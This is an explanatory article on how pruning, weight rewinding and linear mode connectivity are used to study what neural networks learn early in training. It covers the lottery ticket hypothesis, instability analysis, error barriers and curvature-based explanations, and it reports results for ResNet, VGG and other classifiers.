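# Pruning, rewinding and linear mode connectivity as probes of what neural networks learn early in training

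## What are pruning and rewinding, and why use them to study early training?

Pruning removes weights from a neural network, and rewinding returns the surviving weights to values they held earlier in training. Engineers developed pruning to make trained networks need less storage and computation. Since 2019, researchers have combined it with rewinding to study what happens to a network during the first few per cent of its training. They often also use linear mode connectivity to compare two networks trained from the same early state. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures.

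### How a network trains

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. The smallest networks in this literature have about 270,000 weights and the larger ones have tens of millions.

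Before training, the weights are random numbers, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. This is random initialization, and a network in that state can only guess. Training then proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the training program takes a small batch of labelled pictures and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores for the correct labels fall. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it updates each weight:

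new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a setting that controls the size of the move. Most of the networks below are trained using a variant with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. An epoch is one pass through all the training pictures.

"Stochastic" means random. The program shuffles the pictures before each epoch and often flips or crops them at random too, which is called data augmentation. So two runs that start from identical weights see different batches and end with different weights. This randomness, which doesn't include the choice of starting weights, is called SGD noise.

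Researchers score a classifier by its error, the percentage of pictures it labels wrongly, or by its accuracy, the percentage it labels correctly. Training error is measured on the pictures used for training, and test error on pictures held back from it. Three collections of pictures come up repeatedly: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs in a thousand classes).

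A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some training step. Researchers can restart training from it as often as they like, with or without changes. The loss landscape is the loss or error plotted over all possible settings of the weights. For a network with only two weights, it would be a surface whose height is the error, and training would trace a path downhill. The landscape of a network with 270,000 weights can't be drawn, but distances, straight lines and heights in it are still well defined, and the experiments use only these.

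Much happens early in training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tracked ResNet-20, a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 272,000 weights, through 160 epochs of about 400 steps each. Test accuracy was 55% after the first epoch and 91.5% at the end, so the network reached more than half its final accuracy in under 1% of the training time. They also cite a finding by Achille and colleagues that training on corrupted images early on can do damage that later training never repairs, although that sensitive period lasts well beyond the first few epochs.

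### Masks, and why small weights go first

To prune a network, a researcher multiplies its weights, entry by entry, by a mask, which is a list with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to remove. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the weights (0.8, −0.03, 0.5, 0.01) into (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0), so 50% of the weights remain. The result is called a subnetwork and is usually written m ⊙ W, where m is the mask and W is the weights. Sparsity is the percentage of weights removed, so a network at 80% sparsity has 20% of its weights remaining.

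This is unstructured pruning, which removes individual connections wherever they are, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or larger blocks. Engineers like structured pruning because ordinary hardware runs the pruned network faster, but nearly all the work on early training uses unstructured pruning.

A common way to prune a network is to remove the weights closest to zero. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, so replacing a weight of 0.01 with 0 barely changes the sum, while replacing 0.8 with 0 may change it a lot. The rule is only a proxy, since a small weight on a large input can matter. Older methods from around 1990 estimated the harm of each removal from the second derivatives of the loss, which takes much more computation. Still, the simple rule has performed well. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019)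 compared it with two more elaborate methods in more than 4,000 experiments. ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 76.52% accuracy with 80% of its weights removed by size, against 76.69% unpruned. For this result, the first layer was left unpruned and training was lengthened by half. One of the elaborate methods did better at the highest sparsities, and the other failed on ResNet-50.

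### The lottery ticket hypothesis and its early failures

The standard way to compress a network is to train a large one, prune it, and then train what remains a little longer to recover lost accuracy. This often removes 90% of the weights without reducing the final accuracy. Training the small network from the start would take less computation, but researchers who had tried this reported that pruned networks trained from fresh random weights ended up less accurate.

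In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) changed one detail by resetting each weight that survived pruning to the exact random value it had before training. They then trained the subnetwork alone. On LeNet, a network for MNIST with 266,000 weights, the subnetwork with 21% of weights remaining reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy rose slightly at first with pruning and fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights remained. Three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

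As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. LeNet's accuracy then fell below the full network's once about 21% of the weights remained, so the pattern of connections could not explain the success by itself. The original starting values were also not already close to their trained values, because the surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did.

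They called such subnetworks winning tickets because a few connections happen to get good starting values, as in a lottery. Their hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that can train alone, from its own initial values, to the full network's test accuracy in no more steps. They also conjectured, but did not test, that large networks train easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks and are therefore more likely to contain a winning ticket.

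The method already had trouble with deeper networks in that paper. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, it found no winning tickets in VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, or in a 20-layer residual network. The pruned networks did no better with their original values than with new random ones. (The paper calls the residual network "Resnet-18", but its first author later pointed out that it is ResNet-20.) Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in ResNet-20 with a learning rate ten times lower, but the best subnetworks then reached only 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network at the usual rate. They also tried warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero over the first thousands of steps. With warmup, the method found winning tickets in VGG-19 at a rate of 0.1, but no setting they tried worked for ResNet-20 at that rate.

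Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, pressed on this weak point. They pruned 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared original with fresh starting values. At a learning rate of 0.01 the original values won, 90.92% to 89.71%. At 0.1 the two were level, 91.83% to 91.69%, and both beat anything the low rate had produced. Liu and colleagues suggested that small steps leave the trained weights close to where they began, which would make the starting point matter more than it otherwise does. For structured pruning they found no advantage in the original values at either rate. (They also claimed that structured pruning leaves nothing worth inheriting from the large trained network. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports the opposite and blames a poor learning-rate schedule in their comparison, but that dispute concerns compression more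 than early training.)

Gale and colleagues then repeated the lottery ticket experiment at a larger scale, on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, trained to translate English into German. They could not reproduce the effect at sparsities from 50% to 98%, and thought the likely reason was the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks. They set a demanding standard, which was that each subnetwork had to match a network pruned gradually during a full training run. But the gap between the two widened as sparsity rose, and a looser standard would hardly have removed it.

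Part of the disagreement came from researchers measuring at different sparsities. With warmup, VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train to full accuracy from any random starting values. Between 80% and 99%, only the original starting values work. Liu and colleagues made most of their VGG-19 comparisons at the lower sparsities, where random values also work. But sparsity does not explain why the original hypothesis, tested by this method, failed on ImageNet and on ResNet-20 at its normal learning rate.

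### Rewinding to a later point

The idea for the repair came from warmup. Warmup lowers the learning rate only at the beginning, so a high rate must do its harm in the first steps and be tolerable afterwards. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a sparse network may be especially sensitive to noise during those steps. If so, the full network could be trained through them before pruning takes effect. They left the learning rate unchanged and returned the surviving weights to their values at a checkpoint shortly after the start of the original run. This checkpoint is the rewind point, and its step number is k. The original lottery ticket experiment used k = 0.

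It worked with a surprisingly short delay of about 500 steps for ResNet-20, about 100 for VGG-19 and a few epochs out of 90 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The result also extended beyond images. *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that the method roughly matched ordinary pruning by weight size up to 85% sparsity on a 60-million-weight Transformer, the kind of network on which Gale and colleagues had failed.

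A subnetwork rewound to step 500 starts from partly trained weights instead of a random draw, so the lottery metaphor no longer fits. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) therefore call any subnetwork that trains alone to the full network's accuracy "matching". Strictly, a winning ticket is a matching subnetwork rewound to initialization (k = 0), though some later papers also use the term for early rewind points.

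Pruning and rewinding are useful for studying early training, but they save little computing time, if any. To find the mask, one must first train the full network to the end, usually many times.

### From compression method to probe

A ResNet-20 subnetwork with 16.8% of its weights remaining trains to full accuracy when rewound to step 500, but not when rewound to step 0. Something the subnetwork needs must therefore have entered the weights during those 500 steps. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos described this as an "actionable and causal framework" for studying the early phase of training. A researcher can alter the step-500 checkpoint in a specific way, apply the pruning mask and train. If accuracy is unchanged, the property destroyed by the alteration was unnecessary, whereas if accuracy falls to the level reached from step 0, the alteration removed something that mattered.

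Suppose a researcher shuffles the weights within each layer, which changes their positions but not their values. If the first 500 steps only adjusted the overall spread of the weights, the shuffled network should train as well as before. She can also replace those 500 steps by training the full network for a while on blurred pictures or wrong labels, then test whether the resulting weights work equally well as a rewind point.

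Pruning makes it easier to detect what a network needs from early training. If we altered the full network at step 500 and trained it from there, it would recover from most damage because it has so many spare weights. It even trains well from random values. A pruned network performs as well as the full network from the right starting point, but noticeably worse from a wrong one. However, these experiments show only what a sparse subnetwork needs under a given training recipe, and the full network may or may not rely on the same thing.

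Failure at step 0 also has more than one possible explanation. Frankle and colleagues conceded in their 2019 paper that good subnetworks might exist at initialization but that their pruning procedure might not be able to find them. The weights may also gain something other than knowledge about images by step 500. Since warmup can make k = 0 work in some networks, the gain could partly be a position in the loss landscape from which a sparse network can withstand large, noisy updates.

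The more familiar way to study a network's insides is to read its activations, the numbers its neurons produce when it processes a given picture. A researcher might check whether a neuron responds to stripes, or train a simple classifier on the activations to see whether they carry information about colour. These methods can identify very specific information, but they cannot by themselves establish that later training depends on it, because information can be present and go unused. Rewinding experiments show directly that changing the early weights alters the final result, but when shuffling those weights lowers accuracy, researchers cannot tell from the drop alone what the shuffle destroyed.

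If rewinding a pruned network works only after the first few hundred steps of training, those steps may also commit the full network to one region of the loss landscape, so that SGD noise can no longer move it to another. Researchers test this by training two copies of one checkpoint on differently ordered data and measuring the error along the straight line between their final weights. Studies of early training can therefore ask both when the outcome is settled and what the network has learned by then. These are separate questions because a network could be committed to a region long before it has learned most of what it will eventually know.

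## How can two copies of one run show when the outcome is settled?

Frankle and colleagues introduced the two-copy test, which they called instability analysis, in their 2020 paper on linear mode connectivity. If SGD noise no longer matters, the copies should end in the same place. The difficulty is defining "the same place" for two long lists of weights.

### Copying, training and mixing

The test starts with a training run from random weights. At step k, the researcher saves a checkpoint, makes two copies of it, and trains both to the end with the same settings but different SGD noise. Any difference between the two finished networks therefore comes from the noise after step k.

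Call the finished weights W1 and W2. She then mixes them in some proportion α between 0 and 1:

mixed weights = αW1 + (1 − α)W2

At α = 1 this gives the first network, at α = 0 the second, and at α = 0.5 the plain average. The mixing works weight by weight. If a connection has the weight 0.8 in the first network and 0.4 in the second, then at α = 0.25 its weight is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Each mixture is a complete network of the same shape, so the researcher can measure its error on the test pictures without further training. The mixtures for all values of α make up the straight line between the two networks in the loss landscape.

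Averaging two networks' answers is a common way to gain a little accuracy, but averaging their weights is much riskier because the result can be useless even when both networks are excellent. The same neuron might respond to stripes in one network and to round shapes in the other, and averaging its weights may produce a neuron that responds to neither.

With k = 0, the analysis tests the random initialization itself. With larger values of k, it tests whether a period of shared training settles the outcome. Enough shared training must settle it, since copies made after the last step get no separate training and remain identical. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how early this happens.

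### The error barrier

To turn the recorded errors into one number, they take the highest error anywhere on the line and subtract the mean error of the two finished networks. Writing E(W) for the error of a network with weights W:

error barrier = max over α of E(αW1 + (1 − α)W2), minus ½ [E(W1) + E(W2)]

Suppose two copies finish with errors of 8% and 9%, so that their mean is 8.5%. If the worst mixture has an error of 40%, the barrier is 31.5 percentage points. If the worst mixture has an error of 9.2%, the barrier is 0.7 points. (These numbers are invented.)

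Measured errors are noisy, so the barrier is almost never exactly zero. Nobody can test every value of α, so Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values. They averaged the barrier over three random initializations with three training runs from each, nine combinations in all, and called a checkpoint stable if the average was below 2 points. By that rule, the pair with a barrier of 31.5 is unstable and the pair with 0.7 is stable.

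When the two networks are not equally good, the formula gives a positive barrier even if there is no bump between them. If the error climbed steadily from 8% to 9% along the line, the barrier would be 0.5 points, because the highest error is 9% and the mean of the two ends is 8.5%. So most of the 0.7 in the example above comes from the unequal ends. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, avoid this by subtracting, at each α, the two end values mixed in the same proportions as the networks' weights. The choice of formula hardly matters for two copies of one run, which usually finish about equally well. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), states the original formula only for networks of roughly equal loss.

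That formula is still used on much larger models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies it to image and language Transformers, with the loss in place of the error. The two versions can give different results. If a mixture gives every correct label a lower score than the original networks did but still ranks that label first, the loss rises and the error doesn't.

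### Straight lines and curved paths

Researchers sometimes use the word "mode" for a low-loss setting of the weights found by training. Two modes are connected if the error stays low along at least one path between them, straight or curved. They are linearly connected if the error stays low along the straight line between them.

A toy network with two weights shows how different these conditions are. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second, and it should return the input unchanged, so any two weights whose product is 1 work perfectly. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both do, and so does every pair along the curve connecting them, where the product stays 1. But their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56, so the averaged network returns numbers about 56% too large.

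Two groups showed in 2018 that real image classifiers behave like this. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained networks from different random initializations and placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two of them. They used gradient descent to move each intermediate network sideways towards lower loss while keeping the chain evenly spaced, and they added more networks wherever the loss still jumped. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, test error was 8.5% at the ends of the finished path and 8.9% at its worst point.

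Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a simpler shape, two straight segments that meet at a single bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on this path, computed the loss there and moved the bend to reduce it. The resulting paths had nearly constant error. On the direct line between two trained networks, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% for VGG-16 (the same as random guessing with ten classes), 80% for a 158-layer residual network and 66% for a wide 28-layer one. The low-error paths weren't unique. Two searches between the same two VGG-16 networks produced bends 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves.

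Low-error curves exist even between networks that share no training, so finding one between two copies wouldn't show when their outcome was settled. Frankle and colleagues expected such curves between all the networks they compared. A straight line is more informative because error stays low along it for some pairs but not others. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two situations in which error commonly stays low, either because the networks share an early part of their training or because a researcher has first reordered the neurons of one to match the other. Instability analysis deals with the first situation. It also needs no search for a path, so a failure can't be caused by a search that stopped too soon.

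Frankle and colleagues chose the 2-point threshold partly to allow for noise and partly because error rises by similar amounts along the curved paths that the two earlier groups had treated as flat. In Draxler and colleagues' results, the rise ranges from 0.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and reaches 3.3 for small networks on the harder CIFAR-100. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 it is only about half a point, so a 2-point threshold is fairly generous in that case.

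### When the networks became stable

Frankle and colleagues ran the analysis on five unpruned networks. When the two copies split at step 0, only LeNet on MNIST was stable, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between them. For the other four, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. Different shuffling and augmentation of the images is therefore enough to keep two runs of these four networks from being linearly connected, even when they start from identical weights. The LeNet result fits the one earlier example of linear mode connectivity that Frankle and colleagues knew of, in which Nagarajan and Kolter trained simple networks from the same initialization on separate parts of MNIST and found straight lines of constant test error between them.

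The four larger networks all became stable later, as this table of Frankle and colleagues' test-set results shows. The last column compares the distance between the two copies' final weights with the distance the weights move over a whole training run.

| Network and pictures | Stable from | Share of training done | Test error then | Final test error | Distance between copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
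| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% | more than half |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% | more than half |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% | about a quarter |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% | about half |

Other groups have since repeated the experiment. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the original paper, used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The barrier fell close to zero for copies made after two to five epochs, which agrees well with step 2,000, about five epochs into training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) extends the result to ResNet-110, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100. There too, the later the copies were made, the lower the loss on the line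 between them.

It is harder to call stability "early" on ImageNet, where it takes a fifth of training rather than one and a half per cent. The ImageNet results also depend on whether the researcher measures error on training or test pictures. For the three smaller networks, Frankle and colleagues got nearly the same barriers on both. For ResNet-50 the barrier was somewhat higher on training pictures, so stability came later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable on training pictures at any checkpoint they tried.

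Frankle and colleagues describe the outcome as determined from the stable step onwards, and report mainly test error for simplicity. But SGD moves through the landscape of the training loss, so Kwok and colleagues measure their barriers on training data. On that view, the Inception-v3 experiment shows only that from about 16% of training, a mixture of two copies labels new pictures about as well as the copies do, and nobody has shown that the outcome is settled at that point.

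### Do later copies simply have less time to separate?

The barrier might shrink as k grows only because copies made at a later step k have less time to move apart, whatever state the network is in. This explanation was never very likely for the CIFAR-10 networks, which train for about 63,000 steps. Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 still get 97% of the full training time, and they train at the full learning rate until step 32,000.

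Frankle and colleagues also tested the objection directly. They gave every copy a full training run, no matter how late they had made it, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. For both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Fort and colleagues also trained each copy for as many epochs as the original network, and they ran ResNet-20 at a constant learning rate. The usual schedule cuts the rate later in training, which shrinks every subsequent step and could by itself keep two copies close together. At a constant rate, the barrier still dropped within the first few epochs, and the 200-epoch runs were long enough for the distance between the copies to level off. These results rule out training time and shrinking steps as the main explanation in these small networks.

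Neither group reported the full-time control on ImageNet, where it would matter more because ResNet-50 copies made at epoch 18 train for a fifth less time than a full run. But ResNet-50's learning rate isn't cut until epoch 30, so the copies still have 12 epochs of large steps in which to separate. The missing training is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could have changed the epoch at which the outcome appears settled.

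### What the network is like at that point

Frankle and colleagues checked whether networks become stable only once they have nearly finished learning, which would make the result trivial. They looked at the checkpoints before any copying. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 still mislabelled about 25% of test pictures, three times its final error, but it had started at about 90%, so it had already made roughly four fifths of its improvement. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 were at a similar stage when they became stable. ResNet-50 had further to go, at 55% error against a final 24%.

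By the time SGD noise stops affecting which region of the loss landscape these networks end up in, they have learned a lot about the images, though their accuracy is well below its final level.

Measuring the Euclidean distance between weights gives a different picture of how far along training is. When they became stable, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their initial weights than to their final ones, while the two ImageNet networks were already closer to their final weights. Networks don't become stable at a fixed fraction of the distance from initial to final weights, or at a fixed fraction of the training time.

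When two copies of ResNet-20 are made at step 2,000, the distance between them at the end of training is more than half the distance a network travels during its entire training. Yet test accuracy stays at about its full level along the whole straight line between them. The outcome is therefore settled only in the sense that both copies finish in the same region. SGD noise still determines where in that region each copy finishes, and the copies can still label individual pictures differently.

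This is also why researchers can't measure distance instead of the barrier. Frankle and colleagues tried it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The distance between the finished copies shrank by about the same amount each time k doubled, with no visible change at step 2,000, where the barrier vanished. The angle between the two sets of weights gave no clearer signal.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, also found a large distance with a small barrier in a small language model. They trained copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 9,536 steps. At step 200 they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch and kept everything else, including all later batches, the same as in an undisturbed twin. By the end, the two were 44.1% as far apart as models trained from different random weights on differently ordered text, but the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high as the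 barrier between those unrelated models. The experiment shows that this pattern can occur outside image classification. It doesn't establish when a language model of this size becomes stable, because one changed row is a far weaker disturbance than full SGD noise, under which every later batch differs.

The low-loss region between two copies is not uniform, even where the error barrier is about zero. *Entropic Confinement* also measured the curvature of the loss along the line between the copies, meaning how sharply the loss bends around each point. When the copies parted early, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did, in relative terms. When they parted later, the loss was nearly flat and the curvature varied more.

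### Connected at every epoch

A flat line between two finished networks doesn't show whether the copies stayed in the same region throughout training or drifted apart and later came back together. To find out, Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier between ResNet-20 copies, and between VGG-16 copies, after every epoch. They mixed the two partly trained copies from the same epoch and tested the mixtures as they had for finished networks.

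A small barrier between half-trained networks can be misleading, because a mixture of the two can hardly do worse than random guessing, which gives 90% error on CIFAR-10. The barrier can therefore reach only about 10 points when both copies have 80% error, but 80 points when both have 10% error. When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at step 0, the barrier rose quickly as the copies' own error fell, as one would expect if the copies had separated almost at once and only the 90% ceiling had kept the barrier small. When they made the copies later in training, the barrier grew more slowly.

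Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 had essentially no test-error barrier between them at the end of training, and generally none at any epoch after the split. Unpruned networks that ended up connected had generally been connected throughout, although one pruned version of VGG-16 lost its connection and later regained it. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 still has most of its training left. Its two copies move steadily further apart in their weights from then on, but at each epoch a network with the average of their weights classifies test images about as accurately as either copy.

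## Why do copies separate early in training and stay connected later?

Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 0 end with a high error barrier between them, but copies made at step 2,000 don't. Perhaps the network is more sensitive at step 0, or perhaps the noise of the first 2,000 steps is more disruptive than later noise. Instability analysis can't separate these explanations, because the copies receive different noise at every step after the split. To separate them, Kwok and colleagues gave both copies the same noise in *The Butterfly Effect* and disturbed one of them once.

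### One disturbance at one moment

The researchers train a network to a chosen step, make two copies and slightly change the weights of one. Both copies then train to the end on the same batches, with the same random flips and crops, under settings that make every calculation repeatable. Without the change, the two finished networks would be identical, so any difference between them comes from that change.

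Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation adds the gradient of one randomly drawn batch to the weights, so it resembles one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers with the same spread as the initial weights, so it has no preferred direction. They scaled both to a chosen fraction of the size of the initial weights so that they could apply perturbations much smaller or larger than ordinary SGD noise.

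Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At step 0, a batch perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier in the training loss. They then perturbed fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight, about a millionth of the total, was still enough to produce a barrier. That change is smaller than the rounding differences between ordinary runs on the same hardware, so two people who run the same code with the same random seed could end up with disconnected networks.

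This extreme sensitivity is brief. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through training, only a 10% disturbance produced any barrier. A falling learning rate can't explain the lower barriers at step 125. Warmup lasted for the first 2% of training, so the learning rate was still rising and the largest updates were still to come.

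Comparing the two kinds of disturbance also helps to separate the effect of the network's state from that of the noise. At step 0 both caused high barriers, so a perturbation in almost any direction is enough, and the sensitivity comes mainly from the network. Later, the network tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. A checkpoint that is stable under SGD noise may therefore be unstable under another disturbance, and vice versa. A network is stable in Frankle and colleagues' sense once its tolerance exceeds the noise of its own training, and its tolerance keeps rising after that.

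Kwok and colleagues also repeated the original two-copy test, in which SGD noise differs between the copies for the whole remaining run. It gave higher barriers than a single disturbance scaled to match SGD noise at that step. Their method therefore gives a lower bound on the instability caused by SGD noise. If one small disturbance separates two copies, ordinary SGD noise will too, but copies that stay connected after one disturbance may still separate after thousands.

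A barrier might mean only that the same neurons ended up in a different order, which changes the weights but not the function. One test of this explanation used a matching algorithm to reorder one network's neurons so that its weights lay as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not fall. The algorithm finds only an approximate match, so a better reordering could exist, but it does lower barriers somewhat between networks that start from different random weights.

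They also compared activations in layers near the output of the two networks, using Angular CKA. It is 0 when two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar and rises to π/2 when their patterns of similarity are unrelated. Earlier and larger disturbances led to less similar activations, and pairs of networks with higher barriers also had less similar activations. Both checks suggest that the separated copies process pictures differently.

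### How curvature can magnify a difference

The Hessian is a table of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight, that describes how the loss curves around a given setting of the weights. The Hessian of a ResNet-20 with 272,000 weights has about 74 billion entries, so researchers estimate only its main features. The most useful are its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss bends sharply upwards along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue, is nearly straight where the eigenvalue is close to zero, and bends downwards where it is negative.

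Suppose two copies differ slightly along a direction with curvature h. Their gradients then differ by about h times that difference, so after one step of plain SGD:

new difference = (1 − learning rate × h) × old difference

With a learning rate of 0.1 and curvature h = 5, the difference between the copies halves at every step. With h = −5, it grows by half at every step. With h = 25, it also grows by half, but changes sign each time because both copies overshoot the minimum. Small differences therefore grow where the loss curves downwards, or where it curves upwards too sharply for the learning rate.

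If either condition lasted for many steps early in training, a change to one weight would grow exponentially. The rule would also explain why warmup helps, since training stays stable at sharper curvature when the learning rate is lower. But when Kwok and colleagues tracked their ResNet-20 copies through training, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. Disturbances of very different sizes also produced nearly the same curves, whereas under the rule larger disturbances should keep producing larger differences. The rule applies only while the difference is small, so it may describe the first few steps and fail afterwards. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

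Fort and colleagues observed that SGD training after the chaotic start can be approximated by a linear model, which may explain why copies stay connected later. In such a model, the scores for each label change in proportion to the changes in the weights. The usual classification loss is then convex, shaped like a single bowl, so no weighted average of two networks' weights can have a higher loss than the worse of the two.

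The simplest classifier, one with no hidden layers, is exactly linear in this sense. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained one on MNIST and found error barriers of at most 0.12 percentage points in every setting they tried. If a deep network behaves almost like this after a few epochs, copies made then would be expected to stay connected. This leaves open why a deep network becomes nearly linear so soon.

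### Ridges between the copies

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) compares training to walking down a mountainside with ridges at various heights. Two walkers who separate near the top may descend on opposite sides of a high ridge, but if they separate lower down, only a low ridge can come between them.

Singh and colleagues looked for ridges of high error between copies of ResNet-20 made at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15. They measured training error along the line between the copies as training went on. Copies made at epoch 0 had a wide stretch of high error between them throughout. Copies made after one or two epochs descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a ridge lower than the one between the epoch 0 copies had appeared, and it lasted to the end of training. Copies made at epoch 15 had only a slight bump in error between them. The angle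 between the copies' final weights was also smaller for later splits, and smaller still when Singh and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01.

The mountainside is mostly a picture of the result, since it doesn't say why the high ridges lie near the start. Singh and colleagues add a formula that connects the barrier to things they can measure. If the curvature at the two finished networks is similar, then halfway along the line:

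loss barrier ≈ ⅛ × (curvature along the line) × (distance between the networks)²

Doubling the distance between two copies quadruples the barrier, unless the line between them runs in a flatter direction. The ResNet-20 copies from step 2,000 finish far apart but have no test-error barrier between them, which is possible because their weights can differ greatly in directions where the loss barely curves.

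In tests on ResNet-20, the formula gave barriers of roughly the right height. But it relies on the curvature at the two endpoints, and can be very inaccurate when they are far apart. Singh and colleagues give a toy example with a single weight θ and a loss of (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)². The minima are at −1 and 1, so they are 2 apart, and the curvature at each is 8. The formula therefore predicts a barrier of 4, but the loss at the midpoint is only 1.

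### How noise can hold a run in place

Draxler and colleagues found paths of low loss between networks trained from different random weights, but ordinary training with SGD settles near one solution and stays there instead of following such a path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* attributes this to curvature and noise acting together.

Imagine a valley with a level floor and walls that become steeper towards the middle of its length. SGD noise keeps knocking the network off the floor, and the walls push it back. Because the walls flatten out towards the ends of the valley, each push also points slightly in that direction. Over many knocks the network drifts towards an end, although the floor itself is level. In a simple model, let y be the position along the valley, x the distance from the floor and g(y) the steepness of the walls:

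loss = ½ g(y) x²

The average push along the valley is proportional to the strength of the noise and to the relative change in g(y). The effect is called entropic because a noisy system spends more time where more states are available, here the wide parts of the valley.

The experiments used a Wide ResNet, a residual network with more neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers used Draxler and colleagues' method to construct low-loss curves between trained networks. Away from the ends of these curves, the loss stayed roughly level while the curvature rose sharply. The researchers then placed a network on one of the curves and trained it with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the curve after every 15 steps. The network drifted to the nearer end, even when the loss was slightly higher there. Smaller batches and higher learning rates both sped up the drift, as expected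 if noise causes it.

That is good evidence for a push along the curve. But when the researchers stopped returning the network to the curve, SGD moved it away in other directions, so the experiment doesn't establish how strongly curvature confines a network that is free to move anywhere.

Curvature also rises along the line between copies that share early training. *Entropic Confinement* reports this for ResNet-20 and for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, even when the copies split late enough that the loss barrier had mostly disappeared. For both loss and curvature, the researchers divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. The ratio was larger for curvature once the copies split late enough.

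They conclude that the loss steers a network into a broad region early on and that curvature and noise help determine its position within that region later. This is plausible, but the two ratios measure different quantities, and a larger ratio for curvature doesn't prove that curvature has more influence on training. They measured the drift itself only on the curves between Wide ResNets, not on the straight lines between copies.

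If this is right, SGD noise moves copies into different regions early in training but later helps keep each copy in its region.

### Learning rate, optimizer and depth

Altıntaş and colleagues varied the training settings for very simple networks on MNIST. They always split the copies at step 0, so their results show how large the barrier is but not when it disappears. The table gives test-error barriers, in percentage points, for networks without the usual non-linear function in their neurons. Adam is an alternative to SGD that adapts the update size for each weight separately.

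| Layers | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 73.78 | 68.22 |

Even copies of an eight-layer network stayed connected when trained with SGD. With Adam, copies of a four-layer network stayed connected at the lower learning rate but separated completely at the higher one. The effects of depth, optimizer and learning rate therefore depend on one another.

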